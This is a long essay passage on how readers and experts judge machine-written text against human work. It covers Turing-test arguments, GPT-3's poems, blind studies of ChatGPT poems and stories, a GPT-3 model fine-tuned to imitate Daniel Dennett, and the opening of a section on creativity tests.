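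No such machine could exist in practice. If an interrogator could choose from 1,000 messages at each turn, four turns would produce a trillion different conversations, more than five times the number of parameters in GPT-3. A language model that copes with an unexpected conversation must therefore be doing something other than looking it up. In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), Amanda Askell of OpenAI describes a small test of this, in which she made up a language, "Roish", and GPT-3 picked up its rule from the prompt, although the language was almost certainly not in its training data. Askell doubted, however, that anyone can easily distinguish real generalisation from a new combination of things already seen.

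This reply does not refute Block's argument, which is that a machine could in principle pass the test without being intelligent. A pass may still be evidence of intelligence, however, and the impossibility of the giant list rules out one way an unintelligent machine might have passed.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different objection in 2020, a few weeks after the GPT-3 paper. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which depends on a link between words and something outside them. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other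 islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

One claim in the story is that the octopus will fail when a situation is new. Questions like Lacker's can test this prediction, and GPT-3 often failed in this way, though later models do so less. Another claim is that the octopus would not understand the word "bear" even if its advice were excellent, which no conversation could test. Critics can answer that the messages come from people who do see bears and sticks, so the patterns in them carry a good deal of information about the islands. People still disagree about how far such information can replace seeing the things themselves.

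### GPT-3 and the case for the test

Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti (2020) tested GPT-3 on mathematics, semantics and ethics, and concluded that it failed all three tests. They dismissed the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of a general form of artificial intelligence as "merely uninformed science fiction" (quoted in *Imitating Imitation*). *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to them, finds flaws in each test. The mathematics test, for instance, targeted a known weakness in calculation. Failing it shows that GPT-3 was poor at calculating, but leaves open what it could do with language.

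The philosopher David Chalmers, writing for the same collection as Askell, was more interested in where the technology was going. He thought GPT-3 was closer to passing the Turing test than any earlier system, though still not close. Its range impressed him more than its conversation. Melanie Mitchell had given it puzzles that Hofstadter's laboratory once used to study intelligence, such as what iijjkk changes to if abc changes to abd. GPT-3 could answer iijjll, without any training designed for such puzzles. Chalmers saw this as a possible "mindless path" to general intelligence, because predicting the next word very well requires some general abilities. Progress since 2020 has supported that forecast more than Floridi and Chiriatti's dismissal.

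Chalmers was inclined to grant GPT-3 a weak form of intelligence, judged by its behaviour, but he was much less sure that it understood anything, since it never connected its words to perception or action. Bender and Koller had a similar worry. He also doubted that GPT-3 was an agent, and compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. In Askell's example, GPT-3 speaks well of science when the prompt has Sarah say she likes it, and agrees with Bob when the prompt has him call it nonsense. A witness in a Turing test is one such persona, so a verdict on the witness may not apply to the model that produced it.

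The Turing test is easiest to defend if a pass counts as evidence of intelligence rather than proof. We judge other people's intelligence largely by what they say and do, and Turing saw no good reason to hold a machine to a different standard. Jones and Bergen accept that the test offers at best probabilistic support for intelligence, but think it complements ordinary benchmarks because a conversation is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions.

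How much support it offers depends on the questioning. An unintelligent machine is more likely to fail when an expert spends hours testing it on unfamiliar problems than during five minutes of small talk. Interrogators in 2025 mostly based their verdicts on style and the flow of the conversation. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points without changing the model, so much of what the interrogators measured cannot have been its intelligence.

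## GPT-3's poems and stories, and the readers who came after

While Lacker, Marcus and Davis looked for GPT-3's weaknesses, the essayist Gwern, who blamed many of its failures on badly written prompts, spent June 2020 looking for its strengths and found them mostly in poetry and parody. Gwern called the results creative, witty and often beautiful. They also seemed to reverse the usual order of difficulty, since GPT-3 struggled with common sense that children have but could write satire and verse, which adults find hard.

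That was the opinion of one enthusiast who had asked GPT-3 for the poems and picked the best. Over the next six years, researchers and one novelist showed machine-written poems and stories to thousands of other readers, many of whom did not know who had written what.

### Poems and parodies from a prompt

Gwern had already made poems with GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on a collection of poetry. Gwern could not fine-tune GPT-3, so relied on the prompt instead. The method was to imagine that a person had already written the desired piece, type its first few sentences, and let GPT-3 continue. This produced poems, puns, Harry Potter parodies in the styles of other authors, and variations on the "Navy Seal" rant, a boastful threat that circulates as an internet joke. Gwern had never seen GPT-2 manage to parody a style.

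One of the poems that Gwern recommends, "The Universe Is a Glitch", begins "Eleven hundred kilobytes of RAM / is all that my existence requires." The speaker is unidentified, and its technical boast is comically modest because that much memory would fit on a floppy disk. A few lines later the same speaker is a billion gigabytes big. Poetry suits a system that loses track of what it has written, because a generous reader can take this contradiction for the glitch in the title, while in a news article it would be a mistake.

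Gwern also kept a rough count of how many samples it took to find one worth showing. The smallest GPT-2 took a few hundred, the largest took 50 to 100, and GPT-3 took about five, or perhaps only three. The count starts only once a prompt works, so it leaves out the prompts Gwern tried and dropped. Gwern published random samples too, so readers can check the average quality.

Gwern's showpiece re-created a story from *The Cyberiad*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, with GPT-3 as the electronic bard. In Lem's story, an inventor builds the bard, and a jealous rival tries to defeat it by ordering a lofty, tragic poem about a haircut, in six rhymed lines with every word beginning with S. The bard produces the poem at once. The scene resembles Riedl's version of the Lovelace Test, in which a judge keeps adding conditions until the machine fails.

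### Rhyme and the length of a plot

The haircut order is about the worst one could give GPT-3, because the model does not receive letters. A program first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. "Night" and "light" become two unrelated numbers, which don't show that the words end alike or begin differently. The model can learn that they rhyme only from seeing them at the ends of neighbouring lines, and it needs enough examples of each pair. Gwern blamed this encoding for needlessly harming GPT-3's performance on a range of tasks, and rhyme and puns are the obvious literary examples.

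Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun of Kenyon College reported similar unevenness in *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?* (2020). They found that GPT-3 could fail at the simplest language tasks yet excel at harder ones, such as imitating an author or writing philosophically.

Longer stories also exceeded GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. By the third or fourth page, the model no longer had access to the first.

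### ChatGPT against ten famous poets

Later chatbots rhymed easily, and even too often. In a test published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh used five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, regardless of quality. Of ChatGPT's poems, 89% rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the real poems.

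In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations, and said whether a human or an AI had written each. They were right 46.6% of the time. Since half the poems were real, this means they called ChatGPT's poems human about seven percentage points more often than the poets' own. The five poems that readers least often took for human work were all by real poets. Köbis and Mossink's judges could spot GPT-2's poems when nobody had selected them, but these readers could not reliably spot ChatGPT's unselected poems.

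Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by ChatGPT and five by poets, for 14 qualities on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and each of them scored higher than all five of the poets' poems. The largest difference was in rhythm.

Porter and Machery's explanation is that ChatGPT's poems state their theme and mood directly, so people who seldom read poetry understand and enjoy them. On their account, these readers also expect a machine to write badly, so they take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author and mistake a difficult passage of Eliot for a machine's incoherence. Chen and colleagues found a similar link between the pictures people liked most and the ones they judged to be made by humans.

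The explanation fits these readers, 90% of whom read poetry a few times a year at most. It may not fit people who read poetry every week, but the study had too few of them to tell. The choice of poets also helped ChatGPT. Chaucer wrote in the 14th century and Samuel Butler in the 17th, and some of what readers disliked may have been the dated language.

### Stories before a panel of writers

Professional fiction writers gave a very different verdict. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) first asked eight specialists, including novelists, screenwriters and teachers of writing, how they would judge the creativity of a short story. The team turned the answers into 14 yes-or-no tests, grouped under the four headings of an established psychological test of creative thinking: fluency (how many meaningful ideas), flexibility (how varied they are), originality and elaboration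 (how much detail).

Ten other specialists then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three judging each one. Professionals had written 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, had each written 12 more on the same plots. The stories averaged 1,400 words.

The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. ChatGPT's passed 9%, little more than one test per story, and Claude's passed 30%, about four. GPT-4 did best of the three models on originality. The judges agreed only moderately on individual tests (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but their total scores for each story correlated well, at 0.69.

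The tests reflect what people trained in literary fiction value, so they favour stories from that tradition. A gripping thriller might fail several. Still, a gap of eight to eleven tests is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the models apply the tests, and the models' marks bore almost no relation to the specialists'. In 2023, then, these models could not have identified their own best drafts by this standard.

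### Training a model on one author's books

Two years later, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether the gap would remain if a model was trained on a particular author's work. The team, which included a copyright lawyer, chose 50 celebrated writers, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Graduates and students of leading American writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in those writers' styles. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt with instructions and examples. For 30 of the writers, the team also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each one's complete works.

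Two groups of readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, without being told which was which. The groups were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. For each pair, they chose which passage was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

The paper gives most of its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability $p$, the odds of that choice are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds of choosing the human passage are the reverse. Dividing one by the other gives

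$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 0.13, the trained writers' figure for the quality of prompted text, sounds like an eightfold preference for human work. It corresponds to choosing the machine 27% of the time, so they preferred the human passage a little under three times as often. Converted in this way, the share of choices that went to the machine was:

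| Readers | Machine text | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. They chose the machine's passages for quality 58% of the time, up from 27%, though the 58% is the least certain of the fine-tuned results, with a plausible range of about 52% to 63%. Pangram, an automatic detector, recognised 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The amount of training text made no visible difference, so authors with a few books were as easy to imitate as prolific ones.

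The trained writers, then, had been objecting mainly to the house style of chatbots. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and points out that great characters and plots are none of these things. GPT-3 did not have this voice, and fine-tuning a chatbot on a novelist's books seems to remove much of it.

The contest also suited the model, which had been fine-tuned on every book by the author it was imitating, while the human writers had to suppress their own style to imitate someone else's. Copying a page would not have worked because each passage had to meet detailed content requirements, but the task did require using an existing author's voice.

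### Four novelists and ChatGPT

Mark Lawrence, a British fantasy novelist, ran a less formal test on his blog in 2025. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) describes eight very short stories, four of them by ChatGPT. The others were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. The prompt for one of ChatGPT's stories specified roughly 350 words of fantasy about a demon, in a modern setting and "a more literary style".

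About 3,000 people voted on who had written the first story, and 1,129 rated the eighth. Most voters were right about three stories and wrong about three, and they split almost evenly on the other two. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated story, and its four stories had a higher average rating than the other four. One of the novelists took the test and got four of five guesses wrong.

Several readers were pleased to have identified six of the eight. Lawrence replied that about 15% of people would do at least that well by tossing a coin, which is correct because 37 of the 256 possible sets of answers have six or more right.

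Lawrence does not claim that the test was rigorous. The voters were volunteers, more than half dropped out, and people who like long fantasy series tend to give short stories low marks. The four authors normally write such series, so they were working in an unfamiliar form. None of this helped people recognise a machine, but it may have lowered the human scores.

### Stories with the wrong name on them

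In *Bot or not*, published in Judgment and Decision Making in 2026, Villanova University psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg separated the effect of a story from the effect of its supposed author. The paper reports three studies. In the first, each person read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. The preprint lists 1,498 participants. The published version has 1,682, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

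Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones. Readers also rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's stories when they were labeled as human-written.

In the other two studies, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one study and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gave only the lower figure. The preprint correctly describes both results as no better than chance, but random guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 39% if about half of the 905 people took part in that study and each made one choice. Like Porter and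 Machery's readers, the people in that study saw a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The average ratings of these six stories are precise because there were more than a thousand readers, but three human stories are too few to represent human fiction. Other comparisons have come out differently. In three experiments that researchers describe in Down To Earth, over 2,000 people generally found human stories better than ChatGPT's at drawing them into the story's world. Either the choice of stories or the version of ChatGPT could explain the disagreement.

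### What a label does to a blind test

The label affects readers much more consistently than the text does. The readers in Down To Earth's account also found a story less appealing if it was labelled as AI-written, whoever had written it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT under different labels. The researchers tried changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. "Nothing reliably reduced the bias," says Justin Berg, one of the researchers, in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

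In Porter and Machery's study, readers rated poems about 0.8 points lower for overall quality when they believed AI had written them than when the same poems had a human label. They rated poems that ChatGPT had written about 1.0 point higher than human poems. If the two effects add, an experiment with truthful labels would have shown an advantage for ChatGPT of only about 0.2 points, and none if the human poems had been slightly better. A test of the text's quality therefore has to hide its source from readers.

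Hiding the source doesn't fully prevent bias, because readers guess. Someone who suspects a machine wrote the text may rate it lower, just as if it were labeled, and even asking "human or AI?" can raise that suspicion. The safest design collects the ratings before anyone mentions machines, as Samo and Highhouse did with paintings.

Bias can also favour AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that in *Bot or not*, people with a favourable view of AI rated stories labelled as AI higher than sceptics did. Gwern, who praised GPT-3 in 2020, knew the source and admired it. Some critics who scorned GPT-3 also knew the source but did not admire it.

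Readers' stated preferences about labelled stories may not match their behaviour. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Participants said they preferred human authors, but most of them spent the same time and money on reading whether or not the label named an AI.

### Why trained and untrained readers disagree

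A cliché is a phrase a reader has seen too often, so the same sentence can seem stale to one person and vivid to another. Trained writers have read more fiction than general readers, much of it bad drafts by students and colleagues. In the 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers agreed fairly well about which prompted passages were better written (an agreement score of 0.41), while general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08).

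This low agreement helps to explain why chatbots do well with the public. When tastes vary widely, a distinctive passage pleases some readers and annoys others, while an inoffensive one gets moderate approval from everyone. Cameron Jones, who ran the Turing tests with Bergen, made a similar point to Il Foglio, saying that the models learn to be a kind of average, accommodating person who appeals to almost everybody.

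The experts may instead have recognised the chatbot's writing and marked it down for that reason. The more confident the Pangram detector was that a prompted passage came from a machine, the less often the trained writers chose it. General readers showed much less of this pattern. Clichés and similar features of style accounted for only about 16% of the link. Suspicion of machine writing could explain some of the rest, as could faults that the researchers did not measure, such as a dull plot or a false emotion. A fair test would give trained writers false labels, as Sears and Weisberg did with ordinary readers.

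Readers who know literature well can correctly judge a story to be poor and still be wrong about whether a machine wrote it. In *Bot or not*, people who claimed expertise in fiction were no better at identifying ChatGPT's stories, while people who knew AI systems well did better. Experience with poetry did not help Porter and Machery's readers either, unless they already knew the poem.

### Whether short pieces hide the weakness

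Many novelists reply that anyone can seem to write well for a page. Lawrence agrees that AI does best at very short fiction and fails as the work gets longer, and he expected humans to win every comparison in a contest between novellas. He chose short pieces because a test is most informative near the length at which one side begins to fail. In his first round, in 2023, the human writers did better overall. By 2025 ChatGPT did better at about the same length, so the length at which it begins to fail had increased.

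Length is likely to cause trouble because any two scenes in a story can contradict each other. Two scenes make one pair, but 60 make 1,770, and the writer has to keep them all consistent while building towards an ending. Even in a short story, one of Lawrence's readers correctly identified the writer as a machine because of a continuity error that seemed too bad for a human to make in so few words.

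The experiments are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. Machine text compared well with human writing at 100 words among Clark's readers, at around 350 among Lawrence's, and at up to 450 among the general readers in 2025. It did badly at 1,400 words among the specialists in 2023, but they had different training from the other readers and judged older models than Lawrence's voters did. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to give the same readers short and long works by the same model.

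Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet sustain coherence, theme and plot over many thousands of words, but eventually would. They argued that 450 words are enough to show voice and style, which a novelist has to sustain anyway, and that people already assemble books from shorter machine-written passages. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. That figure excludes the human work of turning the text into a novel, which is the work at issue in the argument about length.

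Some authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn from sale after accusations that they used AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). The accusations do not prove that these writers used AI, and a person who uses AI for some chapters still supplies the plot. But the disputes suggest that a complete manuscript is no longer enough to establish who wrote it. They provide little evidence about whether a model working alone can write a good novel. Chakrabarty's team and Lawrence both judged models that newer ones have since replaced.

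### Liking a story and finding it creative

Readers' preferences are mainly evidence of value, one of Boden's three criteria. A reader who enjoys a ChatGPT poem has found some value in it, even if a professor finds it trite. Enjoyment is much weaker evidence that the poem is new or surprising. If Berlyne was right that people like only moderate novelty, readers might well prefer a familiar poem to a very original one.

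Similarly, Porter and Machery's readers scored ChatGPT's poems higher than the famous poets' for 13 of the 14 qualities, including beauty, wit and profundity. The exception was originality, where the difference was only 0.06 points and could easily be due to chance.

A reader of one story also cannot see how much it resembles the others. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* describes an experiment in which some writers could use ideas from a language model. Writers with up to five such ideas produced slightly better stories, which readers found better written, more enjoyable and more likely to have a plot twist, but no funnier. These stories were also more alike than those written without help, so the collection contained less that was new.

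## GPT-3 imitates the philosopher Daniel Dennett, 2022

Three years before Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the works of novelists, a team led by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher best known for his writing on the mind, free will and evolution. Dennett was willing to help, so the team could put the same questions to him and to the model, then ask people to pick out his answers. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, report that experts on Dennett beat chance by much less than the team had expected. The experts picked his answer out of five about half the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

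### How the team trained the model and chose its answers

The team had already fine-tuned GPT-3 on Immanuel Kant and on Schwitzgebel's blog. Unlike Kant, Dennett could comment on the results, an advantage Strasser explained in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. The team trained the new model on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, most of his philosophical work. According to Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, the model went through this text four times, as OpenAI recommended.

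Dennett answered each of ten questions in a short paragraph, on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. The team wrote each question in GPT-3's prompt as if an interviewer had asked it and ended the prompt with Dennett's name and a colon, so the most likely continuation was an answer in his voice.

*Results* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog The Splintered Mind, gives the rules for choosing among the outputs. The team cut each text at the first full stop after it came within five words of the length of Dennett's answer. For his 40-word answer on free will, for example, they cut GPT-3's at the first full stop after the 35th word. They rejected any text that ended too early, and any that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which would have revealed that the model wrote it. These rules eliminated about a third of the outputs. The team kept the first four that remained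 for each question, regardless of quality, and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

Producing the 40 machine answers therefore took only about 60 attempts, and nobody selected the answers for quality. One answer that met the rules, on free will, has "Dennett" announce that his book *Freedom Evolves* will appear next year, although it came out in 2003. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three of the 40 answers at the wrong place, but leaving out those three questions would not have materially changed the results.

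### Three groups of judges

Dennett and Strasser recruited 25 experts on his work. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog, and 57% of them reported a graduate degree in philosophy. For each of the ten questions, both groups had to pick Dennett's answer from five options.

The third group was 98 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific. They answered only five questions. Since most were unlikely to know Dennett, they had to pick the answer by "a well known philosopher". Anyone who got at least three right earned an extra dollar.

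These scores are hard to compare with those from tests that offer two choices, but a standard model of such choices gives a rough conversion. Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of how much it resembles Dennett, and the judge picks the one with the strongest resemblance. The impressions vary along a bell curve, and those of Dennett's own answers are higher by $d$ standard deviations on average. The chances of picking his answer from five and from two are then

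$$P_5 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a given point. The fourth power appears because Dennett's answer has to beat four others. A score of 51% corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.05.

| Judges | Correct, five answers | Rough equivalent, two answers |
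|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 51% | 77% |
| Blog readers | 48% | 75% |
| Prolific participants | 24% | 55% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% of the questions right, equivalent to about 93% if each question had offered only two answers. Most experts got between three and eight of the ten questions right, one got nine, and none got all ten. The blog readers also did worse than the team had expected.

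The experts could thus often tell Dennett's answers from GPT-3's, and Vice's headline about a successful impersonation fits the Prolific group better. When the experts rated how much each answer sounded like Dennett, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly), his own answers averaged 3.5 and GPT-3's 2.3. But an expert chose wrongly whenever any one of GPT-3's four answers seemed more like Dennett than his own did, which happened about half the time.

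### Robots, free will and David Chalmers

The hardest question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs, and whether people's beliefs differ in some important way from those we ascribe to a chess computer. Dennett had written that today's smart machines lack beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts identified his answer, the number expected from guessing.

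Eleven experts chose a GPT-3 answer that said some robots already have beliefs and desires, and that cited Rodney Brooks's work at MIT. Eight chose another GPT-3 answer, which called the difference between chess computers and people very important but denied that it lies in a special internal representation that the computer has. The second answer was longer than the rules allowed because of one of the errors made in cutting the answers.

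The experts had good reason to reject Dennett's answer. In the 1970s and 1980s he became famous for the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's move more easily by supposing that it believes its queen is in danger than by studying its circuits. Dennett held that anything we can predict well this way has beliefs, and he explicitly included chess computers.

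Dennett had grown more sceptical about AI by the time of the experiment, but his later doubts made up a small part of the training text. Schwitzgebel (2025) therefore argues in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's work than Dennett's own answer. Dennett told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still considered chess computers agents of a very limited kind. On this question, the experts mistook the model's answer for Dennett's, but their choice largely reflected the views he had defended throughout his career.

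On free will, 11 experts again preferred an answer by GPT-3. It calls the question huge and complex, distinguishes several types of freedom, and ends after the first example, where the team cut it off. This is a standard opening for compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist. He himself told the questioners that they have free will because they can ask for reasons and weigh them, and that if they lost that freedom, we would have to institutionalize them.

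Readers of the blog disagreed about such jokes. One thought that Dennett's last sentences looked as if a computer glitch had tacked them on. Another recognised him by those same sentences. A third, who knew GPT-3's style, took the remark about institutions for an example of the model's tendency to drift to a related topic. Clark's crowd workers had also drawn opposite conclusions from the same spelling mistakes.

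Experts did much better on the question of what Dennett found valuable in the work of David Chalmers, the philosopher who had commented on GPT-3 in 2020. It was the second-easiest of the ten questions, and the published scores imply that 14 to 20 of the 25 experts got it right. One of GPT-3's answers mentioned a different philosopher, Jerry Fodor. The question also required knowledge of a personal relationship, which books reveal less well than doctrines. One blog reader reported doing better after noticing that Dennett used first names for people he knew, while the model used surnames.

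### What expertise could and could not do

Unlike the crowd workers who judged GPT-3's news articles and stories, the experts knew the supposed author's opinions and could compare his answer directly with the machine's. The gap between 51% and 24% suggests that knowledge helped, although the groups also differed in their interest in philosophy and in how many questions they answered.

Deep knowledge of Dennett seems to have added little to a general training in philosophy. The blog readers scored only three points below the experts, although more than a third of them had read fewer than 100 pages of his work. Knowing an author is also different from knowing how language models write, the skill that later made a few frequent chatbot users very good at detecting machine-written text. Strasser notes that the first version of GPTZero, an early detection program, rated all 40 machine answers as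 human-like.

None of the judges could ask a follow-up question. Schwitzgebel stressed that the experiment was not a Turing test, and he had no doubt that experts would soon have exposed the model in a longer exchange. An example from Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, supports this. His group asked GPT-3 to explain why a person had sat in the front or the back of a car. People usually sit in the front when a friend is driving and in the back of a taxi, but GPT-3 gave explanations such as the passenger's height.

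A single paragraph on free will requires much less, because an acceptable answer can state a standard distinction in the right vocabulary. A questioner could have asked the model to apply that distinction to an awkward case, or to reconcile its claim about Brooks's robots with Dennett's recent doubts.

One reader suggested that the experts would have done barely better than chance if someone had first picked out the best quarter of the machine's answers. Schwitzgebel agreed that their score would have fallen but doubted that it would have reached chance. Köbis and Mossink's results with GPT-2's poems make a large drop plausible.

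### Dennett's reaction and his warning

Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were "pretty good" but that a few were nonsense or got his views completely wrong. He would have endorsed some of the best without hesitation. But he was uneasy about the technology, called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist", and wanted laws against some uses of such systems. The team had asked his permission before training the model and given him the final say over who could use it and which outputs they published.

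In May 2023 Dennett went much further, in an essay for The Atlantic about AI systems that pass for human, which he called counterfeit people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He compared them to counterfeit money, which governments punish severely because it undermines trust. People naturally treat whatever talks like a person as a person. If they can no longer tell the difference, he argued, they will either be easy for the owners of these systems to manipulate or stop paying attention altogether, and democracy needs informed citizens. He wanted to outlaw making or passing on counterfeit people, and to require a digital watermark like the pattern that protects banknotes from copying.

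That October, Dennett said in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) that he had not foreseen how good language models would become and was now giving almost all his energy to the issue. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests, based on Dennett's memoir, that the experiment may have contributed to his alarm.

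Some philosophers found Dennett's warning about counterfeit people inconsistent. They argued that if it is useful to treat a chatbot as having beliefs, then by his own theory it has them, and they asked what was counterfeit about it. But Dennett never held that everything with beliefs is a person, and the intentional stance works a little even for a thermostat. A machine with real beliefs could still deceive people by posing as a human voter or customer. Philosophical Disquisitions makes the stronger criticism that Dennett assumed the harmful uses would outweigh the helpful ones, such as personal tutoring.

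The experiment supports part of the warning. Someone who wanted to fake statements by Dennett would aim them mainly at people who do not know his work. The Prolific participants, most of whom probably did not know it, could hardly tell his answers from the model's. But they could not look him up, and the experiment did not test whether a fake Dennett could change anyone's mind.

Doubts about authorship have since become a practical problem in Dennett's profession. Strasser warned in 2023 that honest authors might be unable to disprove a false accusation. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees to collect suspicious passages and write to the journal's editor. It tells them not to use a detector, on the grounds that the manuscript is confidential and detectors are unreliable.

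### Copied, recombined or new

People who heard the early results asked whether the model was repeating Dennett's sentences. If it was, the experts who mistook its answers for his had been reading his own words. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes two checks, one of which used the plagiarism program Turnitin. The team added the training texts to Turnitin's collection, and the program found 5% similarity between the collection and the machine answers. Similarity below 10–15% is normal for original work, and none of the matches came from the training texts.

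Turnitin does not reveal its method, so the team also searched for identical strings of words. They found five strings of seven or more words and 16 of six words. Most are stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question", and the longest, at 11 words, is mainly the title of one of Dennett's books. Copying does not explain which answers fooled the experts either. One seven-word string comes from a machine answer about robots that no expert chose, while the two popular machine answers to that question contain no matches.

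A reader asked how much Dennett's own answers repeated his earlier work, which would have been a useful comparison. The checks also cover only wording. Strasser points out that a model can reproduce an author's ideas without acknowledgment even if every sentence is new, and that this is arguably a form of plagiarism.

The experiment could not have detected new philosophy, because the model did well by sounding like what Dennett had already written. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a similar model of him, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful model could only quote, while one that strays too far from its source becomes random or generic. If GPT-3 had produced an original argument that Dennett would have admired, experts might well have rejected it as unlike him.

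On the two questions where GPT-3 did best, only Dennett's answers were original. He departed from his earlier view of machine belief, which GPT-3 restated. On free will, he treated the act of asking about it as evidence that it exists, while GPT-3 repeated a textbook distinction. GPT-3 recombined existing ideas in new words, which can still be useful to a reader who has not met those ideas.

A stricter test would use a model whose training text, including the fine-tuning text, was all written before a certain date. Researchers could then ask it about problems that Dennett took up after that date. If it produced one of his later arguments, or a good one that nobody had published, recombination of his sentences would be a much weaker explanation for the answer. Researchers would also need to ask follow-up questions, because the model might produce a promising sentence by accident and be unable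 to defend it.

The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had changed his mind about machines by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible and imagined a replica whose speculations help shape its later answers, so that it might develop as a person does. The 2022 model could not do this because it answered each question separately.

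## GPT-3 takes a psychologist's creativity test, 2022

Psychologists have long used the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), in which people list as many creative uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick, and get credit for unusual answers. When psychologists in Amsterdam gave the test to GPT-3 in 2022, its answers were less original than their students'. Chatbots overtook the average person a year later, but their answers resemble one another much more than people's do.

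### How the test works

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished convergent thinking, which finds the one best answer to a problem, from divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas. The AUT measures divergent thinking. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) lists its usual components as fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality and elaboration (how much detail).

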